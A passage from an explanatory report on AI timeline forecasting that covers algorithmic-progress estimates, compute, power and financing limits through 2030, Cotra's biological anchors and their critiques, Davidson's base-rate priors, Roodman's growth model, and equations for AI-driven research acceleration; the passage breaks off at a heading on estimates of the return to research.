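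*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) fits a statistical model to many AI systems' capability scores, training compute and release dates. With compute held fixed, capability rose by 0.297 units a year. Multiplying compute by e (about 2.7) added 0.168 units. A year of better methods was therefore worth 0.297 ÷ 0.168 = 1.77 such multiplications, or about a sixfold increase in compute (e^1.77 ≈ 6). Much of the uncertainty comes from this division, because its result is an exponent and small errors in it grow large. If compute had half the assumed effect on capability, the same data would give a 34-fold increase a year.

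A simpler method is to pick a level of capability, find the models that reach it, and measure how fast their training compute falls over time. This needs fewer assumptions, but often only a handful of models qualify. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and around a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from these two models alone would give a 5x efficiency gain per month, or about 244 million times per year.

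MIRI's figure measures "catch-up" progress, or how quickly developers can match an existing capability with less compute. Followers have an advantage because they can train a small model on a larger one's outputs, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. Estimates of algorithmic progress usually leave out the compute used to train the larger model. Distillation reduces the compute needed to match existing capabilities but can't by itself produce a model more capable than the one it copies, so catch-up rates are a poor guide to when AI will first reach a new milestone.

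Some of the measured progress may also depend on compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments with small language models in which all the tested innovations together cut the compute needed by a factor of about eight. An earlier estimate for the same decade of progress was 22,000. The experimenters attribute most of the gap to the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, which today's language models use. The Transformer's advantage grows with scale, from 6x at 10^15 FLOP to 26x at 3 × 10^16, and would exceed 20,000x at 10^23 if the trend continued. That last figure is for a scale five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments, so its exact value means little. If the pattern holds, though, part of the apparently steady progress comes from a few old discoveries that help more as compute grows, and that part would shrink if companies stopped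 scaling up.

Better data must explain some of the rest. Epoch AI counts data quality as part of algorithmic progress and notes that capabilities rose over the past year without much growth in training compute. Scale-dependent methods alone could not have produced that rise.

### What remains when spending slows

If training compute grows 5x a year and algorithms improve 3x a year, effective compute grows 15x a year. But if spending on chips can grow only as fast as the economy, at 3% a year, and training runs have reached their maximum length, training compute grows much more slowly. The computing power each dollar buys still grows 1.35x a year, so training compute grows 1.03 × 1.35, or about 1.4x a year.

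Growth in effective compute depends heavily on algorithmic progress. If algorithms keep improving 3x a year, effective compute grows 4.2x a year. But algorithmic progress may slow when compute growth does, because researchers need compute to test new ideas and some methods help only at larger scale. If it slows in the same proportion as compute growth, it falls from 3x to 1.25x a year, and effective compute grows 1.7x a year.

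| Scenario | Training compute, per year | Effective compute if algorithms now improve 3x | Effective compute if algorithms now improve 10x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 5x | 15x | 50x |
| Spending follows the economy, algorithms unaffected | 1.4x | 4.2x | 14x |
| Spending follows the economy, algorithms slow too | 1.4x | 1.7x | 2.2x |

In the 3x column, a hundredfold gain in effective compute takes 20 months at today's pace, a little over three years if the slowdown doesn't affect algorithmic progress, and more than eight years if it does.

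The 10x column reflects the same overall progress in AI today as the 3x estimate, but attributes more of it to algorithms. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about 40% of today's growth with 3x and about 60% with 10x. If the 10x estimate is right, more of today's pace should continue through a compute slowdown, provided that algorithmic progress doesn't depend on compute growth. AI that speeds up algorithmic research could also offset part of the lost growth.

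### The limits expected by 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* examined how long training compute could keep growing 4x a year. It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, would probably be feasible by 2030. The table shows the largest run that each limit on compute growth would allow.

| Limit | Largest run by 2030 (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 |
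|---|---|---|
| Electricity, single campus | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 | 500 to 15,000 |
| Electricity, several regions | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 | 1,000 to 100,000 |
| Chip production | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 | 5,000 to 300,000 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 | 3,000 to 10 million |
| Delays during the run | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 | 150,000 to 5 million |

Epoch AI expected electricity to be the first limit on training runs. The run it considered would use 5,000 times as much compute as that of Llama 3.1 405B, which needed 27 megawatts. More efficient chips, lower-precision arithmetic and longer runs would together cut the power needed for a given amount of compute by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 6 gigawatts. A later white paper by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute, summarised on Longterm Wiki, gives a range of 4–16 gigawatts for the largest runs in 2030.

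Companies have been building quickly enough to make this plausible. OpenAI had 1.9 GW of data-centre capacity for all purposes at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI reports that the company expects "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW, a 6 GW training run would use half of it. The computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Growth has continued even though electricity still limits where and how soon companies can build.

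Chips are scarce in late 2026, mainly because the parts around the processors are in short supply. *Epoch AI's Data Insights* identifies the bottlenecks in 2025 as high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, and advanced packaging, which joins the two. By May 2026, memory made up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% two years earlier, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The hourly price of renting a chip has risen by about 30% this year, so companies that rent have lost part of the usual yearly gain in computing power per dollar.

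The computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from 6x in 2023, and Epoch AI finds no statistically significant sign of a further slowdown. Its 2024 study's central estimate was that a single training run could use the equivalent of 100 million Nvidia H100 chips. Manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million by the end of 2025. If that stock grows 2.5x a year, it will reach 500 million by mid-2029, and a developer with a fifth of it would have enough for such a run. Epoch AI's estimate of the chip limit is therefore still roughly right, as long as someone pays for the chips.

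Training text may run short sooner than the 2024 study suggested. Developers now favour "sparse" models, which use only part of the network for each token (a word or piece of a word) and need more text for a given amount of compute. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that a sparse model trained with 4 × 10^27 FLOP could need 400 trillion tokens, more than the roughly 240 trillion in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The number of tokens needed grows with the square root of compute, so a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need about 2,800 trillion. Using all of Common Crawl five times, which reduces quality only slightly, would supply 1,200 trillion.

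In response, companies now spend billions of dollars on data, including text written by AI models and practice environments where a model attempts tasks and software checks the results. Developers can produce more of both, but nobody knows whether these sources can replace new human text at the scale a 2030 training run would need.

Delays in moving data are a more distant limit. A model processes text in batches, and the chips must exchange results before the next batch can begin. Larger batches mean fewer exchanges, but past a certain size the model learns little more from them. Adding chips therefore can't speed up a run indefinitely, and the nine-month ceiling leaves little room for longer runs. The largest runs had probably passed 10^26 FLOP by 2025, still 30,000 times below the lower estimate for this limit. If they grow 5x a year, they would reach it in the early 2030s.

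### Paying for it

Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build and equip, so the 6 GW needed for the 2030 run would cost nearly $230 billion. The 2024 study left open whether investors would pay sums like that, but so far they have. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects capital spending by the largest cloud companies at $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. In June, Epoch AI expected this spending to exceed the cash from the companies' operations by the third quarter of 2026, after which they would have to borrow or draw on savings to keep expanding.

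Lenders seem willing to fund more AI compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's expansion, which the company announced when its revenue was running below $9 billion a year. The chipmaker Broadcom agreed to cover part of the losses on most of the chip loans if Anthropic stopped paying. Lenders charged 5.75% on the largest of these guaranteed loans and 8.5% on the loans without a guarantee, which also rank lower for repayment. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on AI compute.

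That conclusion depends on revenue continuing to grow. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026. The same lenders would presumably be much less willing to lend after a bad year.

OpenAI and Anthropic can also grow for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips. They had 15–20% of working AI compute at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's illustration, two companies that start with 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples would hold about 80% within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the total. Keeping up 4x growth would then require total capital spending to more than double every year. Even if spending only doubled each year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030 (almost 8% of today's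 world output) and $32 trillion in 2032 (around 30%). Spending on that scale would be affordable only if AI had already transformed the economy.

### Why the 2030s look slower

If a milestone has not arrived by about 2030, these limits make it less likely to arrive in any given year after that. At 15x a year, effective compute grows by 4.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) in four years. In the slower scenarios, at 4.2x and 1.7x a year, the same increase takes about 8 and 20 years respectively.

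Suppose a forecaster has no idea how much effective compute AGI needs and spreads the probability evenly over the next 12 orders of magnitude. Effective compute now grows by about 1.2 orders of magnitude a year, so AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each of the next few years. After growth slows, the yearly chance falls to between 2% and 5%. The forecast therefore peaks before 2030 and has a long tail, so AGI could still arrive in the 2030s. Many published timelines have the same shape.

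Growth in compute may slow before funding runs out. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it. Buying up to $1 billion of chips takes about six months, while a new data centre typically takes one to two years and a new chip factory four to five. Investors also like to see returns from one expansion before they fund the next, so longer lead times delay later expansions too. A simple extrapolation of OpenAI's spending in 2025 puts a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but allowing for lead times moves it to about 2035.

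OpenAI's spending has not slowed yet. The extrapolation used growth of 2.2x a year, and Epoch AI's November 2026 estimate is 3x. Companies can also shorten lead times, as xAI did when it built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. Lead times for chip factories seem harder to shorten.

Whitfill and colleagues turned a compute slowdown into dates. They assume that researchers improve algorithms by running experiments and that ideas get harder to find, so a steady rate of algorithmic progress requires ever more compute for experiments. Past compute and time horizons both grew at constant rates. From these assumptions they derive a simple rule:

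growth rate of time horizon = constant × growth rate of compute

If the growth rate of compute halves, the doubling time of AI's time horizon rises from seven months to 14. Under OpenAI's 2025 spending forecasts, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, this rule delays a one-month time horizon at 50% success from 2029 to 2033. At 80% success, the same horizon arrives seven years later than the trend implies. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the remaining growth takes place after the slowdown. If extra compute also buys less capability at larger scales, as the flattening in the data may indicate, a one-week horizon at 50% success arrives seven years late, compared with two years in the main version.

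The one-week result looks too pessimistic, since the best models reached roughly that length in autumn 2026. Whitfill and colleagues started from the older seven-month doubling time. At the pace since 2024, AI would reach a one-month horizon in 2027, before the slowdown in OpenAI's forecast begins, so the slowdown would delay only harder milestones. Their rule also leaves out AI's own contribution to research, but adding human researchers to the model barely changes the rule. Halving the growth rate of compute then cuts the growth rate of the time horizon by 45% instead of 50%.

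### The price of longer reasoning

Toby Ord argues that progress has already become more expensive in a way that figures for total compute don't show. Until 2024, companies mainly scaled up pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord writes that this scale-up stalled and that companies turned to reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model works through problems and learns from whether its final answers are right. The model may write thousands of tokens before it learns from a single result, while in pre-training it learns from every token. RL also teaches models to reason at greater length before answering, which takes more compute every time someone uses them.

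In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord uses charts that OpenAI published for its reasoning models to compare the effects of using more compute for reasoning and for reinforcement learning (RL) training. On a mathematics test, 100 times as much compute for reasoning raised the score from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in RL training raised it from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the gain. Matching the gain from 100 times more reasoning would therefore take about 10,000 times more RL training.

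Early increases in RL compute were affordable because companies started from so little. If RL accounts for 1% of a model's training compute, multiplying it by 100 only doubles the total. Multiplying it by 100 again makes the total about 50 times larger. Ord concludes that most further gains from this approach will have to come from longer reasoning. Developers can spread the cost of training over millions of users, but each user's reasoning costs extra, so staying on trend would make the best models much more expensive to run.

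Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that new capabilities are often expensive to use at first but then become cheaper. Scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, took 43 million tokens with an OpenAI model in April 2025 and 5 million with a newer one that December. The newer model's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of a fixed capability falls 5–10x a year across tasks. It warns that benchmarks may exaggerate the fall, because small distilled models tend to do better on tests than in real use.

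Epoch AI also doubts the 10,000x figure. OpenAI removed the numbers from the charts' compute axes, and Ord estimated his slopes from a few data points for early models. In a separate study at much smaller scale, one RL method improved more than twice as fast with compute as another. OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was still a small part of the training bill, so later models probably gain more from RL.

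The reply is a strong argument that high prices won't last long, but a weaker one that the first system to reach a milestone will be affordable. Later cost reductions don't affect a forecast of when AI can first do a task at any price. They do matter for milestones that include a cost limit, such as the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI, which allows at most five times the cost of human labour. A system that initially cost 50 times as much as a human worker would meet that definition 12 to 17 months later if its cost fell at Epoch AI's rate.

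## Forecasts from brain comparisons, base rates and growth history

In 2020, when no AI system came close to AGI, Ajeya Cotra used the human brain, the only existing general intelligence, to estimate how much effective compute AGI would need. Two of her colleagues at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, tried methods that didn't require such an estimate. Tom Davidson treated AGI as a research project that had failed every year since the 1950s and asked how likely such a project was to succeed soon. David Roodman extrapolated from the growth of the world economy since ancient times.

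### Six estimates of the compute needed

Cotra's milestone was transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She had in mind a jump in world economic growth from about 3% to about 30% a year. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) gives six estimates of how much compute it would take to train such an AI with the methods of 2020. Cotra called each estimate a biological anchor.

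The lifetime anchor counts the computation a person's brain performs before the person reaches peak productivity. Cotra assumed about 10^15 operations a second for a billion seconds, or 32 years, which gives 10^24 FLOP. That is only ten times the compute DeepMind used in 2019 to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft. But AI learns much less efficiently than children do. GPT-3, for example, trained on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of reading. Cotra therefore put the median a thousand times higher, at 10^27 FLOP.

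The evolution anchor is an estimate of the total computation in all animals' nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra took the average ancestor to be something like a nematode, a tiny worm, performing 10,000 floating-point operations (FLOP) a second, with 10^21 of them alive at any time. Over 10^16 seconds, that comes to 10^41 FLOP.

Most of her weight went to three anchors that use the brain only to set the size of the AI. They assume a neural network that performs 10^16 operations per "subjective second", the time it takes to process what a person would process in a second. A network like those of 2020 would then have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The training compute is

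operations per subjective second × horizon length × number of data points

The horizon length is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network made it better or worse. It is about a second for predicting the next word and could be years for learning a new profession. This measure differs from METR's time horizon.

With the simplifying assumption that the network needs one data point per parameter, a horizon of 30 seconds gives 10^16 × 30 × 3 × 10^14, or about 10^32 FLOP. A nine-hour horizon gives 10^35, and a one-year horizon 10^38. These figures are close to the medians in the table. The medians for the network and genome anchors come from a 2022 summary by Epoch AI, and the weights are Cotra's own.

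| Anchor | Basis | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain from birth to age 32, times 1,000 | 10^27 | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | Horizon of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, long horizon | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium-horizon network | Horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long-horizon network | Horizon of 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 15% |
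| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any anchor | – | – | 10% |

Cotra then reasoned that if AlphaStar's level of compute were enough to train transformative AI, some company would already have done so and made a fortune. She therefore assigned zero probability to amounts below 10^23 FLOP and reduced the probability of amounts up to 10^27 FLOP, which removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's distribution.

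### From the anchors to 2050, then 2040

Cotra converted compute requirements into dates by projecting how much compute developers could afford. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years and that the price of computing would halve every two and a half. She also assumed that, after 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest country's GDP. Until spending reaches that cap, these rates together multiply effective compute by about 2.5 each year.

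Cotra's forecast gave an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050. The long tail comes partly from the spread of the anchors. The medians for the lifetime and evolution anchors are 14 orders of magnitude apart, and effective compute growing 2.5x a year would take about 36 years to increase that much.

By August 2022, Cotra had moved her median forecast for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040, with about a 15% chance by 2030, as Stein-Perlman (2022) reported in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*. The main reason was that she now thought AI able to do most AI research would be enough, because it could soon develop the remaining capabilities, and that developers could train it with short horizons. She had also underestimated how much computing a dollar bought in 2020 by nearly a factor of ten,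 which equals about two and a half years of growth at the rate she assumed.

### Whether biology says anything about AI methods

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, rejected this approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that how much compute a task takes depends on the method, so the amount that brains or evolution used is a poor guide to what a method nobody has invented yet will need. He expected AI sooner than Cotra did. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* mentions that he gave the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously.

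Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argued in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism concerned assumptions about how transformative AI would be developed that the report explicitly did not make, though he agreed with many complaints about the report's weaknesses. In the Cold Takes post *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he defended the anchors as a way to set limits on plausible dates.

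That defence is much stronger for the upper limit than for the lower one. Evolution produced human intelligence by blind search, and engineers should be able to do better. By Cotra's estimate, AlphaStar's entire training took less compute than one second of evolution, but it could do far more than the first jellyfish-like animals. Biology provides no comparable lower limit, because there might be a method that needs less compute than the brain's. Cotra argued against very low compute requirements largely on the grounds that companies had not yet built transformative AI with that little compute.

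*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* criticizes the averaging. Multiplying rough guesses can work well, since five guesses that are each off by a factor of two in random directions typically give a result off by less than a factor of five. But if one of the guesses has no connection to reality, neither does the result, and averaging it with others hides the problem. The essay's example is the evolution anchor, where nematodes supply more than 90% of the computation even though what happens inside a worm has no obvious bearing on how humans evolved. Roodman reviewed a draft of the report in April 2020, and according to *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, his main criticism was also of the report's "ecumenical" approach.

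Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replies that the extreme anchors cancel out, so a forecast based only on a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours or days would give almost the same dates. This is a fair answer about the worms, but the forecast still depends on the horizon length, which Cotra called her biggest source of uncertainty. She thought anything from one second to several years was plausible. The three network anchors together span nine orders of magnitude in horizon length, a range that would take about 23 years to cover at 2.5x growth a year.

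### Why the dates now look late

Alexander revisited the report in February 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He considers a median in the 2050s no longer plausible and attributes the error mainly to underestimating algorithmic progress. Cotra predicted spending and chip prices fairly well, but she expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year. Epoch AI later estimated the yearly gain at 200%, a tripling.

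Cotra had relied mostly on a study of image recognition, which found that researchers cut the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 system, 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving it every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers cannot optimise directly for a goal that nobody has reached. Alexander cites later research showing that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like AlexNet's, where researchers had already found the simplest improvements. Cotra had warned readers that algorithmic progress was the part of her model she had "spent the least time thinking about".

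A millionfold gain in effective compute takes about 15 years if it grows 2.5x a year, but only about six at the 10.7x a year that Alexander quotes from Epoch AI's data.

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* instead blames Cotra's estimate of how much compute AGI needs. It argues that this estimate was the hard part and that she got it badly wrong. It notes that Daniel Kokotajlo, who praised her model, kept its structure but replaced the biological anchors with his own estimates of the compute required.

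Changes to a related model allow a rough comparison of the two errors. In 2023 Davidson extended Cotra's approach to include AI's contribution to AI research, and his model predicted full automation of the economy around 2040. *Takeoff speeds update* reran the model with newer figures for the growth of effective compute and a new estimate of the requirement, based on what AI could already do. It assumed that the best systems of late 2024, at about 10^27 effective FLOP, could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks. Davidson had estimated that going from 1% to 100% automation would take six orders of magnitude more effective compute. Going from 2.5% to 100% would take a little over five, so full automation would need about 2 × 10^32 effective FLOP instead of the original 10^36.

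| Change to Davidson's model | Full automation of the economy |
|---|---|
| None | About 2040 |
| Faster growth in effective compute | Late 2034 |
| Lower compute requirement | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

In this model, the requirement affects the forecast slightly more than the pace does. Alexander's explanation is correct but incomplete, because faster algorithms alone would leave the forecast well into the 2030s.

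The new requirement is also uncertain. According to the update, its 2.5% figure is hard to ground in data. However, varying that figure between 1% and 10% changes the requirement by only about one and a half orders of magnitude, which is less than a year and a half of growth at recent rates. The six-order gap matters more. Davidson based it partly on how animals' behaviour changes with brain size, so the model still uses a brain comparison, though no longer to set the total.

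Nobody can yet check Cotra's original forecast against the outcome, because transformative AI has not arrived. Both retrospectives compare her dates with newer forecasts, which could themselves be too early. Progress so far is enough to test only the lowest anchor, the lifetime anchor. If algorithms improved by 3x to 10x a year for five years, the largest training runs of 2025, at about 10^26 FLOP, would be equivalent to 2 × 10^28 to 10^31 FLOP with 2020 methods. That range is well above the lifetime anchor's median but below the short-horizon network's.

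### Measured capability replaces the brain

Forecasters can now place AI systems on a scale of measured capability and estimate how much further they have to go. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains that the original AI Futures Model used METR's time horizons to set the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder. Forecasters using this method must guess how long a time horizon the milestone requires, instead of how a brain compares with a computer.

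Cotra, who now works at METR, gave AI a 10% chance in January 2026 of almost fully automating AI research that year and a 5% chance of outperforming top human experts, according to a summary of her forecasts for Planned Obsolescence. Weeks later, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that her forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative. She was judging progress by METR's time horizons rather than by comparisons with the brain.

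The anchors are still useful for checking very late dates. Anyone who thinks AGI is centuries away has to explain why even evolution's 10^41 FLOP would be too little, or why developers will never approach that amount. The anchors are a poor guide to the next ten years, when a difference of a few orders of magnitude decides the answer. Epoch AI notes that Cotra's model also left out new approaches to AI and outside events such as regulation. Cotra thought her results probably overstated the chance of AGI by very early dates, because of unforeseen bottlenecks, and understated the chance by late dates, because researchers would have time to find other routes.

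### A project that has failed for seventy years

Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines* (2021) forecasts when AGI will arrive, using almost no information about AI beyond how long researchers have tried to build it. They have pursued something like AGI since 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field, and have not succeeded. Davidson defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person, at no greater cost.

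Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of success on the next attempt at 1 in (n + 2) after n failures. It is a poor starting point for forecasting AGI because in 1956, with no failures yet, it would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and a 98% chance within fifty years.

Davidson instead let the forecaster choose the first year's chance, 1 in m, by looking at how often other ambitious research efforts succeed. After n failed years, the chance for the next year falls to 1 in (m + n). The chance of failing in each of the next k years is a product,

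(m+n−1)/(m+n) × (m+n)/(m+n+1) × … × (m+n+k−2)/(m+n+k−1)

Each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it, which leaves

chance of success within k years = 1 − (m+n−1)/(m+n+k−1)

With m = 300, Davidson's central choice, and 70 failed years by 2026, the chance of success within the next ten years is 1 − 369/379, or 2.6%. The table shows how much this chance depends on m.

| First-year chance | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years |
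|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.9% | 5.6% | 10.6% |
| 1 in 300 | 1.3% | 2.6% | 5.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | 0.9% | 1.8% |

If the yearly chance of achieving AGI starts at 1 in 300, seventy years of failure lower it only to 1 in 370, because someone who started with such a low chance would have expected the early decades to fail. The long record of disappointment in AI is therefore weak evidence that AGI is still far off.

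### Counting effort instead of years

A calendar year is an odd unit for counting attempts, because far more people work on AI now than in 1956. Davidson also counted attempts by research effort and by computing power.

Suppose researchers' total effort since 1956 amounts to 70 attempts, an average of one a year, and that this total doubles every ten years. The next decade would then contain 70 attempts instead of 10, and the next two decades 210 instead of 20. With m still at 300, the chance of success within ten years rises from 2.6% to 16%, and the chance within twenty years rises from 5.1% to 36%.

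Computing power has grown so fast that counting each operation as part of an attempt would put nearly all the attempts in the last few years. It makes more sense to count each fixed percentage increase in computing power as an attempt. For example, suppose the largest training run has grown by 21 orders of magnitude in 70 years, and each 0.3 orders counts as one attempt. Growth of 5x a year, or 0.7 orders, would then add 2.3 attempts a year, and ten years at that pace would give a 6% chance. If growth slowed to 1.4x a year after four years, the ten-year chance would be 3%, barely more than counting calendar years gives, and the 20-year chance would be slightly lower than under the calendar-year count.

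Davidson considered several versions of the calculation and put the chance of AGI by 2036 at about 8%. Plausible assumptions gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

All of these versions leave out how well AI systems perform, so a year in which AI learned to write software counts as just another failure. Davidson meant the result as a starting point for someone about to look at the evidence, and for that purpose the difference between 2.6% and 16% is important. If the progress of the past few years is 20 times more likely if AGI arrives within a decade than if it doesn't, a starting probability of 2.6% rises to 35%, and one of 16% rises to 79%. The factor of 20 is invented and open to dispute, but the calculation shows that expecting AGI within ten years doesn't require overwhelming evidence.

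In his 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson took a different approach from his earlier forecasts and simulated how investment and automation would increase effective compute. In the median run, AI went from being able to do 20% of tasks to all of them in three years.

### Growth that speeds itself up

World output grew by a small fraction of 1% a year for most of history. Growth reached about 1% a year in the nineteenth century and about 5% in the 1960s. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), Roodman fitted this record with a model in which a larger economy grows faster. Leaving out the random shocks he included, its core is

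growth rate = a × Y^B

where Y is world output and a and B are constants. If B is zero, growth is steady. If B is above zero, growth speeds up as output rises, and output becomes infinite after a finite time,

years until infinite output = 1 / (B × current growth rate)

With B at 0.5, an economy growing 3% a year today would grow 6% a year in 33 years and 30% a year in 60. Its output would become infinite in 67 years.

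The usual explanation for such a pattern is a feedback loop. A larger economy could feed more people, more people had more ideas, and better ideas enlarged the economy. The model does not include AI, but it implies that growth of 30% a year, the rate Cotra associates with transformative AI, would continue a very old trend instead of breaking with recent experience.

Roodman estimated B at a little over one half, and his median date for infinite output was 2047. Since no economy can produce an infinite amount, he took this result as a sign that the model lacked something and that steady growth might not last.

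The 2047 date also conflicts with recent growth. By the formula above, reaching infinite output by then would have required growth of about 7% a year in 2020, while the world economy normally grows at about 3%. The model predicts that growth speeds up as output rises, but growth has been slower since around 1970 than in the decades before, although output is several times larger.

The feedback loop could explain the slowdown. As families became richer, they had fewer children, and world population growth fell from about 2% a year in the late 1960s to under 1% today. More output no longer led to more people and, through them, more researchers. AI could restore the link, because a company can use its profits to buy more AI workers much faster than a population can grow. On this view, we should expect a slowdown after population growth has slowed and before research is automated.

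This reply defends the mechanism, but if acceleration depends on AI replacing human labour, the history of world output cannot show when that will happen. The early data are also weak, because estimates of world output before 1500 rest largely on guesses about population. The data fit a few abrupt changes, such as the arrival of farming and industry, about as well as they fit a smooth acceleration.

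Economists who study AI and growth now model automation directly, as Epoch AI did with its GATE model. *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that this work persuaded Epoch AI's researchers that explosive growth could occur in a wider range of scenarios than they had thought. In the same simulations, the ideal level of AI investment in 2025 was $25 trillion, about half of what all the world's workers earn in a year. Epoch AI says this is largely because automating so much work would be enormously valuable. Investors have committed only a small fraction of that sum, either because they underestimate AI or because the model leaves out obstacles they can see.

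## Models in which AI speeds up AI research

In the feedback loop that Roodman found in economic history, a larger economy supported more people, who had more ideas. AI could create a faster version of this loop, because a new AI system can start work on its successor almost at once. The mathematician I. J. Good described this loop in 1965. He argued that a machine more intelligent than any person would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a better machine than itself, and "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

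*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that the loop can run through a whole research operation of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, not only through a program that rewrites its own code. Each round of improvements has to add to the capacity for the next.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the explosion Good called unquestionable may not happen even if AI can do all the research, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Economists have measured this effect in agriculture, drug development and computer hardware, where steady progress has taken more and more researchers. Harder problems do not rule out an explosion, though. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) explains that progress can still speed up if the capacity for work grows faster than the work each improvement requires.

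### When the loop accelerates

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use an equation from the economics of innovation to work out which effect wins. Their co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The equation is

rate of increase of A = A^(1−β) × E^λ

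where A is the level of AI software and E is the amount of research labour. The return to added labour, λ, is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. With λ at 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress about 1.5 times as fast. The other constant, β, sets how fast ideas get harder to find. With β at 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate that the same researchers can achieve by 29%.

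Once AI does all the research, E rises in proportion to A, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Dividing both sides by A then gives

proportional growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

where c sets the starting pace. Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β and fades if it is smaller.

Forecasters usually express this condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, called the return to research. It is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If r is 2, doubling research effort doubles the software twice, which doubles the AI workforce twice. If r is 0.8, doubling research effort produces less than one doubling of the workforce, and the loop weakens with each cycle.

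The table shows what happens when λ is 0.6 and the first doubling of A takes 12 months.

| r | β | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Tenth doubling | Ten doublings in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 1.11 times | 31 months | 16.7 years |
| 1 | 0.6 | The same | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.93 times | 6 months | 7.5 years |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.81 times | Under 2 months | 4.7 years |

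When r is above 1, progress accelerates, but the acceleration can be slow. If r is 1.2, software has to double 33 times before it improves ten times as fast as at the start, which takes over 13 years. If r is 2, it takes 11 doublings and less than five years.

The example assumes that AI does all the research from the first day, although in practice automation spreads gradually and AI would already have sped up the work by then. It also leaves out the compute needed for experiments, the time it takes to train each new model, and any shortage of data. It holds λ and β constant, so A becomes infinite in finite time whenever r is above 1 (just over five years when r is 2). In reality, r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches the limits of what computers can do.

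### Estimates of r

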